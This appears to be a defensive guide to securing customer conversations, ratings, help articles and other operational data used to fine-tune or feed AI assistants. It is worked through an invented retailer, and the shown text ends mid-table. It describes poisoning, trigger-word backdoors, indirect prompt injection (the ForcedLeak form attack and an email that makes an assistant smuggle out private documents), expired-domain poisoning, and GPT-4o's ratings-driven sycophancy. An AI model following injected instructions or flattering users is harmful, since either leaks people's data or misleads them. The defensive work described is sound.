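# Securing the operational data used to fine-tune and run AI systems

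## What operational data is and how it reaches a model

Operational data is the data an organisation produces or receives while running a system, including customer conversations, ratings, internal documents, database records, and software activity logs. Many organisations use it to adapt a general-purpose AI model to their own work. This is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, using billions of numbers, called weights, learned in earlier training. An organisation can train the model further on operational data, which changes the weights, or include the data in the model's input alongside a question, which leaves them unchanged. Either way, the data can contain an attacker's text, and the model's answers can reveal confidential records.

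The example here is an invented retailer whose support assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. Customers rate 4,000 of them, or 2 per cent. The assistant looks up facts in 10,000 help articles. Once a month the retailer selects 20,000 conversations, a tenth of the total, and trains the model on them.

### Why a company's own database belongs to a supply chain

A data supply chain includes everyone and everything that writes, moves, changes or stores data before a model uses it. The retailer's conversations sit in its own database, but customers wrote half of every conversation, and some help articles may contain text that a manufacturer or a contractor supplied. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the three US agencies wrote with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats the data used to develop, test and operate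 AI systems as a critical part of the AI supply chain. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, likewise lists the operational data that a live system processes as a source of risk, along with third-party models, application software and infrastructure.

The contents also change every day. A software buyer can examine one version and refuse to install any other, but there is no fixed version to approve when 200,000 new conversations arrive each month. Before training, staff and scripts export the conversations, remove names and duplicates, correct errors and add labels, and each step can alter the data. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that human reviewers can introduce errors at this stage by accident or on purpose, and a single compromised component in the cleaning software could change training data without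 anyone noticing.

Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that existing access controls, monitoring and encryption could deal with many of the risks to AI data. He makes an exception for training data that an attacker has deliberately corrupted, which needs to be filtered. For example, access controls wouldn't stop a customer from typing a misleading message into the retailer's chat window, because the customer has permission to type there, and encryption would preserve the message as written.

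### How the data gets into the model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. For the retailer, each example is a customer's message and the reply it received. The training software feeds in the message, measures how probable the model makes each successive token of the reply, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the reply more probable. Over 20,000 conversations, the model learns what the replies have in common, such as a tone of voice and a returns policy. The procedure doesn't check whether the replies are right. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies three openings for an attacker during fine-tuning: the training data, the definition of the task and the way training optimises for it, and the interface through which a customer orders fine-tuning from a provider. Someone who only chats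 with the retailer's assistant can reach just the training data, but that may be enough for an attack.

Altering every weight is expensive, so the retailer trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original model unchanged. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, the adapter for one large table of weights W consists of two thin tables, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is a small file that the retailer can replace every month or remove to restore the original model. Its small size doesn't protect it from bad data, because an adapter that can learn the retailer's refund policy can also learn a false one.

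Preference training uses ratings instead of model replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The retailer's 4,000 ratings would be a signal of whether users like the answer.

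A company can also learn from users who never press a rating button. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages. Their method computes the probability of each token in a reply twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the follow-up message added, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a user demands a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Adding the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

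The team began with about 20,000 logged conversations between real users and two older OpenAI models, and kept the 14,000 that contained a follow-up. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark that counts how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. On it, the 8-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and the 4-billion-weight version from 37.9 to 46.1. The smaller version fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The comparison with the retailer is loose, because the retailer's adapter learns to imitate replies, while the researchers used users' reactions to train their models. Still, the amounts of data are similar, which suggests that one month of customer conversations is enough to change how a small model behaves.

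Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input without changing its weights. To prepare, the retailer cuts its 10,000 articles into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A vector database stores them. When a customer writes "my parcel never came", the software makes an embedding of that sentence too and looks for the closest passages, often by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An article called "Late and missing deliveries" can rank first even if it shares no words with the question. The software then combines the best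 few passages, the question and the company's standing instructions into one input, from which the model writes its answer.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that retrieval lets an organisation change a system's knowledge without retraining. This is useful because a new returns policy can take effect as soon as the index includes the new article, but a wrong article can take effect just as quickly. Closeness between embeddings measures how similar texts are in subject, so a false article about late parcels may be as close to a question about them as a true one.

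### How long the influence lasts

The place where a piece of text ends up determines how long it can affect answers.

| Where the text sits | Example at the retailer | How long it can influence answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's input only | A customer's message | One answer, or the rest of the conversation if the software sends the earlier messages again |
| In a store that the assistant searches | A help article | Until someone deletes the document and its indexed copies |
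| In the weights | A conversation among the monthly 20,000 | As long as anyone uses that set of weights |

Deleting a conversation from the retailer's database does not change an adapter already trained on it. Machine unlearning techniques aim to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, but NIST reports attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest outnumbering a few bad examples with many good ones, but add that this works only during training. Withdrawing the adapter and training another without the bad conversation is more reliable. This removes the conversation's influence if the retailer trains each month's adapter from the original model, but the influence can carry over if training continues from last month's adapter.

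Text also moves between these places. A customer's message shapes one answer today, is stored in the log, and may be used to fine-tune the model's weights next month. If messages were selected at random, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being used. A rule that favours long, polite or highly rated conversations raises that chance for anyone who can imitate one.

In some systems, operational data becomes training data within a single turn. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines services that update an adapter during a conversation. After every turn t except the last, the service computes a new adapter state φ_t = U(φ_{t−1}, q_t), where q_t is the user's latest query and U is the update rule. The query is both context for the conversation and training data for later turns, so a user who chooses the sequence of queries controls how the adapter changes. This influence is stored in the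 weights but lasts only for the session, because the adapter starts from zero each time. Classifying such a system therefore requires knowing both whether it changes its weights and when it resets them.

### Poisoning, backdoors, injection and leakage

Data poisoning means adding or altering data to make a model that uses it behave as an attacker wants. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models to review security alerts and poisoned the models to consistently dismiss genuine alerts from one user. Fine-tuning otherwise looked like an improvement.

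A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, and the dismissed alerts are an example, with the user's identity as the trigger. NIST gives the example of a word, planted through poisoned training data, that works as a universal jailbreak by getting any request that contains it past the model's refusals. Ordinary test questions will miss this backdoor unless one happens to contain the word.

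Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in data that a model reads and wrongly treats as instructions to follow. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In July 2025 Noma Security reported a case, which it named ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents (systems in which a model can act through software tools). According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with a web form for sales enquiries switched on. An outsider could type malicious text into the form, which saved it to the company's customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the model would read the stored text and follow it, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. This could have leaked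 customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce has since patched the flaw.

Leakage is disclosure of confidential data to someone not entitled to it, through a model's output or through the systems around it. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, leaked data both ways. Kim (2021) reported that it gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. The data belonged to users of a dating-advice app, who had submitted their private chats to the chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses, and had put 100 million messages into a database from which the chatbot picked its replies. Emptying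 that database would have stopped the chatbot from repeating stored messages, but the model trained on users' messages would have remained. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages along with its models on the code-sharing site GitHub, where people could read them without using the chatbot. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900. A class action led to a judgment in June 2025, now under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

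### Accidents, and one standard for new data

The chatbot's answers exposed private data without any known attacker, and other accidents with operational data are possible. A reviewer might label a wrong answer as correct, or a faulty script might copy one complaint five hundred times. OpenAI had a larger accident in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

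Usage differs on whether such cases count as poisoning. Karlsen and Eilertsen include unintentional bad data in their definition, while NIST leaves failures without an adversary out of its taxonomy. The narrower sense is more useful to someone choosing defences, because attackers can adapt to them. A spot check that catches careless labels this month will probably catch them next month too, but an attacker who learns of the check can write examples that pass it. It is harder to tell accidents from attacks by their effects. As a rule of thumb, NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that slow change in a model's results points to data drift (a shift in the data a system receives that needs no attacker), while abrupt change points to an attack. However, an attack that adds only a few examples a month would look like drift.

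The agencies set one standard for accidents and attacks alike. Whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, they say, the organisation must test the model again and handle that data under the same security standards as training data. Their ten recommended practices give the details. The principle is expert judgement, not an experimental result, but it follows from how training works, since an update treats a customer's conversation and a vetted example in the same way. The retailer therefore has a new training set to secure every month, and its 4,000 ratings count as training data as soon as they affect a training run. It also has good reason to hold its 10,000 help articles to the same standard. Read literally, the sentence about data entering "the model" might leave out documents that the assistant only retrieves, but the sheet as a whole covers data used to operate AI systems, and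 ForcedLeak required no training.

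## Mapping the data and deciding what to train on

An organisation can only secure the data that it knows its model uses, so the work begins with an inventory. Many organisations may find this hard. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, includes a pre-workshop survey in which 78 per cent of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, so the percentage is a weak guide to organisations in general.

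### How to make the inventory

The simplest method is to start at the model and work backwards. List everything that can enter its input or its training set, and trace each item to the people and software that produced it. Then answer five questions about each source:

1. Who can write to it? Include anyone who can make text appear there, not just people with editing rights. In the ForcedLeak case, outsiders could write to a company's customer database by filling in a web form.
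2. Who may read it? Permissions often differ between records in the same source.
3. Which steps process it, and who runs them?
4. How long can it influence the model's answers?
5. How can the organisation withdraw it, including every copy?

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, adds questions about which vendors can access the data, how they use it, and whether any of it goes abroad. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide from a non-profit foundation, counts an organisation's own departments as possible suppliers. At the retailer, the team that trains the assistant doesn't write the help articles and may not know which contractor did.

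Suppose the assistant also looks up orders, reads manufacturers' product pages and logs its own actions, and managers have proposed giving it internal documents such as supplier contracts. The inventory then has seven rows.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it | Steps that process it | How long it influences answers | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer conversations | Any customer; the assistant | That customer; support staff | Export, redaction, removal of duplicates, labelling, training | One conversation, then the life of any adapter trained on it | Delete the log entry and training copies; retrain the adapter |
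| Ratings | Any customer, including one with several accounts | Support managers | Matching to conversations, scoring, training | The life of any adapter trained on them | Delete the rating; retrain the adapter |
| Help articles | Content staff and contractors; manufacturers supply some text | Anyone | Editing, splitting into passages, embedding, indexing | Until removal from the index | Delete the article, its passages and their embeddings |
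| Order records | Checkout software; warehouse staff; customers, in free-text boxes | The customer who placed the order; support staff | Database query | One conversation | Correct or delete the record and any copies in logs |
| Manufacturers' web pages | The manufacturer; anyone who takes over its site | Anyone | Download, text extraction | One conversation, or longer if the software keeps a copy | Block the site; delete stored copies |
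| Internal documents | Staff; suppliers who send contracts | Varies by document | None yet | None yet | Nothing to withdraw yet |
| Activity logs | The assistant's software, which copies text from other sources | Engineers | Collection, storage | None, unless someone trains on them | Delete the entries |

Some entries in the table are easy to miss. Customers can write to the order database because the checkout page has a box for delivery instructions. No outsider writes directly to the activity log, but the software copies customers' messages and order details into it, so the log needs the same protection as that data. To check the table, the retailer could pick one real conversation, find every copy, and time how long it takes to remove them all. It should also revise the table when OWASP recommends updating records of data and models, such as when a new training set arrives or there is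 a major new version. The exact files used in each training run belong in a separate signed list, called a manifest.

### Routes, threats and trust boundaries

The Coalition for Secure AI lists four routes by which data enters a system that a company builds around an existing model, and the retailer can check its inventory against them. The first is continuously updated outside sources, which for the retailer include the manufacturers' web pages. Ordinary database queries bring in order records, searches by embedding bring in help articles, and fine-tuning brings in conversations and ratings. The retailer should add a fifth route, the customer's current message, which the coalition discusses elsewhere.

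On every route, the retailer can encrypt conversations on disk and on the network, but the coalition points out that models generally need unencrypted data to operate. Some server therefore holds customers' messages as plain text, and whoever controls that server may be able to read them. For this reason, the coalition wants carefully defined trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system with different owners or rights, and where the organisation checks what crosses. The retailer has one between the chat window and its own software, one around the order database, and one wherever messages leave for a vendor's servers.

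The training environment also needs access limits. Developers usually test ordinary software with fake data, but OWASP notes that a team training a model needs real and often sensitive records. It recommends separate areas for preparing data and for training, each open only to people who need it. If the hardware supports it, confidential computing can hide the data from engineers even while the machine is processing it.

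In the coalition's seven-row threat table for data, provenance is the record of where data came from and who has held it, and lineage is the record of every change to it between the source and the model.

| Threat | What happens | Controls that the coalition lists |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage through output | An answer reveals sensitive information | Filter and audit outputs; limit the rate of similar queries |
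| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates an external source and changes the model's behaviour | Validate data; track provenance; look for anomalies in new data |
| Feedback data privacy | Users' feedback contains personal information | Anonymise it; encrypt storage; set retention periods |
| Cross-RAG contamination | Information passes between separate retrieval systems | Isolate data; track lineage; audit the boundaries |
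| Vector database injection | Someone alters embeddings or their labels to change search results | Validate inputs; sanitise embeddings; restrict access |
| Vector space attacks | Someone exploits similarities between embeddings to steer the system | Monitor for anomalies; test with attacks; apply "dimensional security controls" |
| Embeddings confusion | Embeddings conflict because they come from different models or have low precision | Use trusted models; standardise and improve the embeddings |

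The data table works as a checklist but gives little help with setting priorities. The coalition doesn't rank the threats by likelihood or harm, offers no test results for the controls, and leaves "dimensional security controls" undefined. Four of the seven rows concern retrieval. The poisoning row mentions only external sources, although the retailer's customers can poison a database the retailer owns. Indirect prompt injection, data drift, the extraction of training data and the manipulation of feedback appear in the coalition's separate tables on applications, models and infrastructure, so someone working from the data table alone would miss them.

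The retailer can use the inventory to make its own ranking of attacks, based on how many people could carry out each one and how long the effect would last. Poisoning ranks near the top because any customer can write a conversation, and an adapter trained on it may stay in use for a month. Leakage also ranks near the top because any customer can question the model. Embeddings confusion can wait because it would spoil ordinary searches, which normal testing should reveal. Cross-RAG contamination can't occur until the retailer runs a second retrieval system.

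### Attackers and what they can reach

An ordinary user needs no special access to attack the system. At the retailer, they can write messages, ratings and delivery instructions, see the assistant's replies at once, and adjust the next attempt. One person can also pose as many users. OWASP gives the example of someone who opens fake accounts and posts positive reviews so that a system trained on those reviews recommends a product more often. Users can also attack confidentiality by asking the assistant for other people's data.

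Document authors can reach more people, since one false help article can affect every customer who asks about its subject. The author need not be an employee. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes an outsider, Bob, who emails an employee, Alice. When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply, hidden instructions in Bob's email cause it to search documents that only Alice may read and encode their contents in the draft, which she then sends to him. The researchers report that such an attack can succeed even when people review both the email and the draft.

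Suppliers can deliver a dataset, a model or an adapter that is already corrupt. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that bad third-party data can compromise both the model trained on it and later models built on that model. Comparing a file with the supplier's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, can't reveal changes made before publication, as NCSC-NZ notes.

Insiders can bypass the application. The Coalition for Secure AI describes people with storage access who overwrite training data or alter a finished model while hiding their tracks. They can also change how much of the training data comes from each source, which gives bad data more influence without altering any records. Even without changing anything, an employee who isn't allowed to open salary files might learn their contents by questioning a model trained on them.

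Someone who controls a website can change its text after the retailer has checked it. The attacker may be the site's owner, or a stranger who registers a manufacturer's domain name after it expires. OWASP describes the same weakness in datasets that consist of links, such as LAION-400M, a large collection of image links.

### Retrieval, fine-tuning or exclusion

With retrieval, the organisation keeps control of individual records. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, notes that an organisation can easily update, delete and disclose the contents of a retrieval database, unlike what a model has learned. The software can also check a user's permissions before adding a document to the model's input. In Bob's case, it would have to check both his permissions and Alice's,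 because he receives the result.

The drawback of retrieval is that the model reads other people's text while answering, often alongside the customer's private details, and instructions hidden in that text can take effect immediately. OWASP recommends the same security controls for retrieved data as for training data because both shape the model's behaviour. DSK warns that facts from the model's earlier training can still appear in answers, and that adding retrieval does not change the fact that a model was trained unlawfully.

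Fine-tuning removes the boundaries between records. In the example that Bhatt and colleagues give, a company trains a model on documents that include confidential pay policies, then gives the model to an employee outside the personnel department. The model may reveal the policies in paraphrase even if it has memorised no sentence exactly. The researchers' remedy is a strict rule: a user may have the model only if that user may read every document used to train it. If U is the set of users, D the set of training documents and A(d) the set of people who may read document d, the rule is

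U ⊆ A(d) for every d in D.

When an administrator has already chosen the users, software can apply the rule by checking each document once and keeping those that all the users may read. Otherwise, there is a trade-off between serving more people and including more documents. Suppose the retailer has 500 staff and 1,000 internal documents. Everyone may read 600 of them, only the 40 finance staff may read another 300, and only the 5 personnel staff may read the last 100. A model for everyone can use 600 documents, a model for finance 900, and a model for personnel 700.

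Bhatt and colleagues propose several methods, one of which chooses the combination with the most permitted pairs of user and document. Here it would choose the model for everyone, which has 500 × 600 = 300,000 pairs, against 36,000 for finance and 3,500 for personnel. That model would be of little use to an accountant, however, because it is trained on none of the finance documents. Finding the best combination exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The team instead tries each distinct access list as a starting point and adds anyone else who may read all the resulting documents.

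Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's documents. The *Copilot Tuning overview* says that tuned agents return only information that users may access. But according to the administrator guide, the system copies the chosen documents and records their permissions at the time of tuning. Later edits to the documents don't change the copy, and their retention periods and leak-prevention rules don't carry over to it. Someone who later loses access to a document could therefore still use a model trained on it until the owner changes who may use the model. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises customers to treat each tuned model as a copy of its training data. This fits the general advice of the NSA, CISA and FBI to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input.

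Separate adapters for separate groups would restore some of the lost permissions. *Permit* (2026) describes domain-specific adapters as closer to a company's usual access rules than general safety training is, but hard to scale to fine-grained permissions. If the retailer had ten departments and staff could belong to any combination of them, it might need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 adapters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach also handles changes in permissions poorly. The retailer could instead tell one model the rules and rely on it to refuse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled with several interacting rules. Newer models may do better, but a permission check before retrieval is still safer because a model can't reveal a document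 that never entered its weights or input.

Deletion is also harder after fine-tuning. According to *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French data protection regulator CNIL, an organisation generally can't identify which weights correspond to a particular person. If European data protection law applies to the model and someone validly asks for erasure, CNIL's main solution is to delete the person's training data and retrain. The organisation may handle several requests in one retraining run, but must normally respond to each within one month, or three in complex cases. The retailer's monthly schedule roughly fits these deadlines, provided each adapter starts from the original model. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the final recommendations require output filters or other measures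 where retraining would be disproportionate. A filter can block an answer but doesn't remove the information from the weights.

Retraining also depends on access to a training service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and that remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A customer who receives an erasure request after the January cutoff could keep running a tuned model but couldn't retrain it on OpenAI's service. The retailer can avoid this dependence by downloading an open-weight model and training the adapter itself.

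Experts disagree about the benefits of fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues argue that it teaches a model specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does, and that it lowers running costs by shortening the input. DSK cites the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, which advises against using fine-tuning to teach a model knowledge but says it can help a model keep to a style, attend to particular details and handle search results in special formats. DSK also cites a study in which retrieval and fine-tuning each improved results independently. For the retailer, Fraunhofer's advice is the better starting point, because prices and policies change more often than the tone of a good reply.

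Excluding data avoids both sets of risks. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to remove unnecessary data before training, and it makes sense to keep such data out of retrieval too. However, the assistant then can't answer some questions, and staff must handle them.

### What the retailer should do with each source

The retailer can settle each case by asking whether the assistant needs the data, whether every user may read it, how often it changes, and who can write to it.

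| Source | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help articles | Retrieve | They are public and change often |
| Order records | Retrieve for the logged-in customer only | Each customer may read only their own orders |
| Manufacturers' web pages | Exclude live pages; copy checked text into help articles | Outsiders can change a page at any time |
| Internal documents | Exclude | Customers may not read them |
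| Activity logs | Exclude; keep for investigations | They hold private text and the assistant doesn't need them |
| Ratings | Fine-tune on scores, without written comments | They show what customers like, but comments may contain personal details |
| Customer conversations | Fine-tune on a redacted selection, if a trial shows a clear benefit | They can teach tone and procedure, but contain private details |

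For order records, the login system should supply the customer's identity to the database query. If the model supplied it, a customer might persuade the assistant to look up someone else's orders. If the retailer stores copies of manufacturers' text, whoever controls the website it came from can't use it to attack the assistant at run time, but staff must keep the copies up to date. The retailer should not train on the ratings until it can limit how much one person with many accounts can affect a training run.

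Conversations are the hardest data to handle. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, the retailer couldn't train on them at all, because every customer uses the assistant and no customer may read another's messages. Redaction brings the text closer to something anyone may read, but the researchers don't consider it a guarantee. Example conversations written by staff are a safer substitute. NCSC-NZ also suggests synthetic data modelled on the real content, which is less sensitive but may retain some of the original details.

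The retailer should therefore compare three assistants: one with only retrieval and written instructions, one trained on staff-written examples, and one trained on redacted conversations. Real conversations are worth the extra risk only if the assistant trained on them does clearly better than the other two. Even then, the retailer should leave out conversations about payments, health or disputes. It should also keep past conversations out of the retrieval database, since Scatter Lab's chatbot drew its replies from a store of users' private messages.

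## Admitting data and recording where it came from

Data from an approved source still needs checking each time it arrives. Intake is the procedure for moving a new batch from its source to the data store that the training software reads. It should keep harmful files out and create a record that anyone can use later to check whether the data has changed. At the retailer, intake applies to the month's conversations, examples written by staff, and text copied from manufacturers.

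### Six steps from arrival to the training store

1. Copy the batch into quarantine, which is isolated storage where new data waits until someone has checked it. Neither the training software nor the assistant can read from it.
2. Check the files. Reject unexpected formats, scan for malware, and confirm that the batch has the right number of records and fields.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of every record. This is a short code that changes if the record changes.
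4. Sign the list of hashes, so that others can tell who approved the batch.
5. Enter the source, date, hashes and signature in a log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
6. Copy the batch to the training store, compute the hashes again and compare them with the log.

NCSC-NZ recommends quarantining data from outside the organisation and automatically scanning it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The retailer should treat its conversations with customers as outside data too, because customers wrote part of each one. It seems better to keep rejected files in quarantine for a few weeks, since investigators may need them, although NSA, CISA and FBI say an organisation should not store suspicious data at all.

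Restricting file formats protects the retailer more reliably than scanning for malware. Some files can run code as soon as a program opens them. The Coalition for Secure AI singles out pickle, a Python format for saving data, and suggests plain formats such as JSON instead. If the retailer accepts conversations only as JSON, it will reject a pickle file even if the scanner doesn't recognise the code inside. The same applies to open-weight models the retailer downloads. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which malicious model files passed the security checks of popular sharing platforms, and recommends formats that can hold only weights.

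Redaction and labelling change the conversations, so the cleaned version needs its own hashes, signature and log entry. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise signing the original, storing each lasting change as a new entry, and having the person who made the change sign it. The retailer must therefore keep the unredacted conversations for a time, and it should set a date for deleting them.

### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

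SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a record's hash matches the stored one, the record is the same as when the stored hash was computed. A match doesn't show who computed the stored hash, and if an intruder replaces both the record and its hash, the two will still match.

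A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys. The signer combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this data. Anyone who steals the private key can approve any data, so the retailer should keep it in a separate service that lets engineers request signatures but not copy the key. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and having certificate authorities confirm who owns each key.

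The log protects the order and completeness of the record. In one common design, each entry e_n gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

h_n = H(h_{n−1} ‖ e_n),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the retailer should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every month. NSA, CISA and FBI want a signed, append-only ledger for this reason, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed.

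The log should contain hashes instead of conversations, because a customer may later ask the retailer to erase their data. Someone could still recover a short message from its hash by guessing the words, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, store that number with the record, and delete both together.

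All these checks compare data with an earlier version of itself, so NCSC-NZ's warning about checksums also applies to hashes and signatures. They can show that data matches its source, but not that the source was clean. This limit matters more for operational data than for a purchased dataset, because a customer's misleading message passes every check. A record made at intake can reveal an insider's later edit to that message, but detecting that the original was misleading requires examining its content. For images and other media, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend content credentials, which are signed notes on a file's origin and edits, but add that these can't establish whether the content is true.

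### Content that changes between review and download

Some datasets, such as LAION-400M, consist of links to images that each user must download, because storing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the image at a link after the dataset's maker has seen it, for example by buying the expired domain, so later users download a different image.

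Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, by buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, another image list, for $60. That is roughly 40,000 of the about 408 million entries in LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release the team found that 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

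The researchers bought some of these domains and logged requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60 per cent of trials, the model misclassified the image they had chosen. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

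After the team contacted the makers, six datasets began to publish a SHA-256 hash of each picture, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would discard 62 per cent of the pictures still available.

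In 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the price estimates and recommended the same hashes, along with periodic checks by whoever maintains the list. Text gathered from the open web has no approved original to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, and they advise organisations that can't examine such data not to use it.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which criminals exploited an expired domain. They registered the old domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to serve card-skimming code to more than 40 online shops that still loaded the service's script. The paper proposes blocking content from recently registered domains. The retailer could use a similar rule when it refreshes its copies of manufacturers' text. It should store the text that staff reviewed, compare hashes at each refresh,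 and send any change to a person, especially if the domain has a new owner.

Frontrunning is an attack on datasets that copy a live site at a known time. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the copy keeps the edit even if moderators later reverse it. When Carlini and colleagues studied the attack, Wikipedia published snapshots of its English edition twice a month. The software copied articles in a steady order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. About 32 per cent of reversals took more than an hour, so many bad edits would have lasted long enough to be copied. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles, and between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent in other languages. They made no edits, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these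 figures.

They proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90 per cent, of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply moderators' corrections before release. The team found that moderators caught 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day would reduce the share of bad edits that get through from 50 to 10 per cent.

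The mid-month snapshots ended in January 2026, and a new export system replaced part of the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of the foundation behind Wikipedia. This change halves the number of opportunities an attacker has each year. However, the old system still exports the file that contains current articles, and a monthly snapshot can be as predictable as a twice-monthly one, so the change doesn't prove that the weakness is gone.

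Both attacks could also happen on a smaller scale at the retailer. If the list of approved training data held only conversation numbers, someone could edit a conversation after its review, so the list also needs hashes. If the export always ran at midnight on the last day of the month, an attacker could send many misleading messages that evening. The retailer can give staff time to notice them by exporting only conversations that are at least a week old.

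### A manifest for one monthly run

The manifest is the signed list of what went into a training run. The Coalition for Secure AI wants it to record each source's version and origin, hashes, token counts and every transformation of the raw data. The retailer's manifest for November might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Support adapter, November 2026 |
| Starting point | Original open-weight model, version 2.1, with the hash of its file; no earlier adapter |
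| Source A | 20,000 customer conversations from October; 8 million tokens; hash of the set |
| Source B | 1,000 examples written by staff, version 12; 0.4 million tokens; hash of the set |
| Exclusions | Payments, health and disputes; anything less than a week old at export |
| Sampling weights | A 80 per cent, B 20 per cent; 25,000 draws; random seed 4117 |
| Processing | Redaction script 3.2, duplicate filter 1.8, labelling guide 5, with a hash of each |
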